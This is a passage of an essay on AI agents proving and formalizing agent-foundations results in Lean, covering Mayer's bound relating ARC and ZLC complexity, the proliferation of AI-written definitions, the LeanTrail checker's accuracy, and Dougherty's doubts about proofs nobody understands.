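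Kosoy had a fast predictor whose number of mistakes is at most proportional to ARC(x) · log n, where n is the length of the word. If ARC were never much larger than ZLC, the predictor would also do well by the zipline measure. Kosoy proved that ARC is larger by at most a factor of order n^(1/3), and asked whether this was the best possible. It isn't, as Mayer (2026), in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, proved. For every word,

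ARC(x) ≤ 2 n^(1/4) · ZLC(x),

and some words come close to this limit. For a word of 10,000 letters, the guaranteed factor drops from about 97 to 20. But it still grows as a power of n, which is too fast for the predictor's guarantee to carry over. The two measures are not interchangeable, and this is the kind of fact that helps people choose between definitions.

AI agents did most of the work. They found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. OpenAI's Codex found the first upper bound of order n^(1/4), apart from a logarithmic factor, and Anthropic's Claude found the first lower bound to match that exponent. In later rounds, the agents replaced earlier proofs with simpler ones. The two companies' agents reviewed each other's work, and Codex checked that the Lean statements matched the paper. Codex also audited the whole paper four times, and three times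 it found errors, which the agents corrected.

Mayer chose the questions, read the main text in full, and compared it with the Lean definitions and the statements of the three main results. Reading also revealed a gap that needed a person's attention, a missing converse in an argument about a restricted kind of zipline program. This division of labour is workable for recent notions, with AI rewriting the proofs as often as needed and a person reading a few definitions and statements.

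The paper does not test redefinition, though, because Kosoy had already fixed both measures. It does mention an alternative to ARC. ARC is inspired by a standard method of data compression, and a closer analogue would allow only copies that run to the end of the word. ARC already allows every description that this stricter definition allows, so the new measure is never smaller than ARC, and the lower bound holds without a new proof. The upper bound might not hold for the new measure, and AI agents now seem well suited to settling that. Whether the stricter measure is the right one depends on how useful it is for prediction, and no proof about either measure settles that alone.

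Words made of letters are also easy to examine. Anyone who doubts the definition of zipping can try it on three short words, as above, but no similar calculation would settle whether a thermostat is an agent.

### More dependents, and more decisions

AI provers' speed makes repairs easier, but it also lets them build on a definition faster. In eleven days, the Fermat agents wrote over five times as much Lean as mathlib contains. A definition that would once have had a few dozen dependents after a year could have thousands after a week.

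AI provers repair proofs faster but also produce more proofs to repair, and these two effects may cancel out. The number of human decisions still grows with the number of theorems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a change of concept affects 180 theorems. AI agents repair every proof overnight, but someone who knows the theory needs ten minutes per theorem to decide whether to keep it, restate it or drop it, which adds up to 30 hours. If the agents have meanwhile used the old definition in 1,800 theorems, the decisions take 300 hours, so faster proving has made redefinition harder.

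This calculation probably exaggerates the problem. Most formal theorems are intermediate results that no one needs to read, and the agents could discard them and start again from the statements that matter. Mayer's paper had three such statements. The calculation applies to a library such as mathlib, where many people rely on many different results. A small group working on agency could avoid the problem by keeping a short list of the theorems it cares about.

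The definitions themselves are a more serious worry, because AI now writes so many of them. Fu and colleagues note that agents tend to invent definitions for the problem at hand even when the library already has suitable ones. Rival definitions then multiply without anyone choosing them. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the Fermat code is not yet in a form mathlib would accept, but Kevin Buzzard says in Anthropic's announcement that such code is now robust enough to build on. If he is right, people will build on it, including on definitions that no person has read.

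AI can do some of the reading as well. Before working on a statement, the Fermat agents usually had other agents check whether it was true, which caught several false ones. LeanTrail, a system described by Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, checks whether a Lean project contains what a paper claims. In one project, the paper asserts that a single constant works in every case, while the Lean statement lets the constant depend on the case. The Lean version is much weaker, and it compiles. (The false theorem about Higgs fields confused the same two things.)

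LeanTrail classified about 92% of 98 definitions and theorems correctly with either of two language models as the judge. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 18% of the items that LeanTrail reported as fully formalized were not. With GPT-6 Sol, there were no such errors, but LeanTrail recognized only about half of the items that were fully formalized. There were only seven of those, so the estimate of half is very uncertain. Venturim and colleagues still want a person to confirm each positive result.

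Their method also takes the paper as the standard. That is reasonable for a settled theorem, but in a young theory the paper's definition may be wrong. An AI judge would have passed a faithful Lean copy of Kosoy and Appel's first bridge transform, even though the copy would have had the same fault as the original.

### A proof that nobody understands

Quinn Dougherty, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic doubt about using proof assistants in agent foundations. Dougherty imagined aliens sending us a gigabyte of Rocq code that proves the Riemann hypothesis before we have a proof of our own. Running the file would give us evidence, but in Dougherty's view it wouldn't oblige us to believe the result, because we wouldn't understand the proof. A friend suggested splitting a million lines among a thousand experts. Dougherty guessed that this would make the result two or three times as trustworthy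 as running the checker alone would.

Something very like Dougherty's scenario has now happened. The original Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about a gigabyte long, assuming sixty characters a line, and the Lean community certified it within a day. The scenario is therefore a weaker reason to doubt machine-checked proofs than it once was.

A related doubt has held up better. Dougherty thinks that people in agent foundations mostly want to understand why something is true, and that formalization won't help them much if the theorems become too intricate to follow. The pupils in Lakatos's classroom found a better concept by seeing which step of the proof failed. If AI agents repair every failed step overnight, the theory's authors may never learn that one of the failures came from a bad definition.

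Agents can report what they notice. During the Fermat run, one worked out why a statement excluded the prime 2, and another found a counterexample that showed why a claim needed an extra condition. Someone revising a definition would want to read these remarks. They come from a selection, made mostly by Claude itself, from the reasoning behind 13 million lines.
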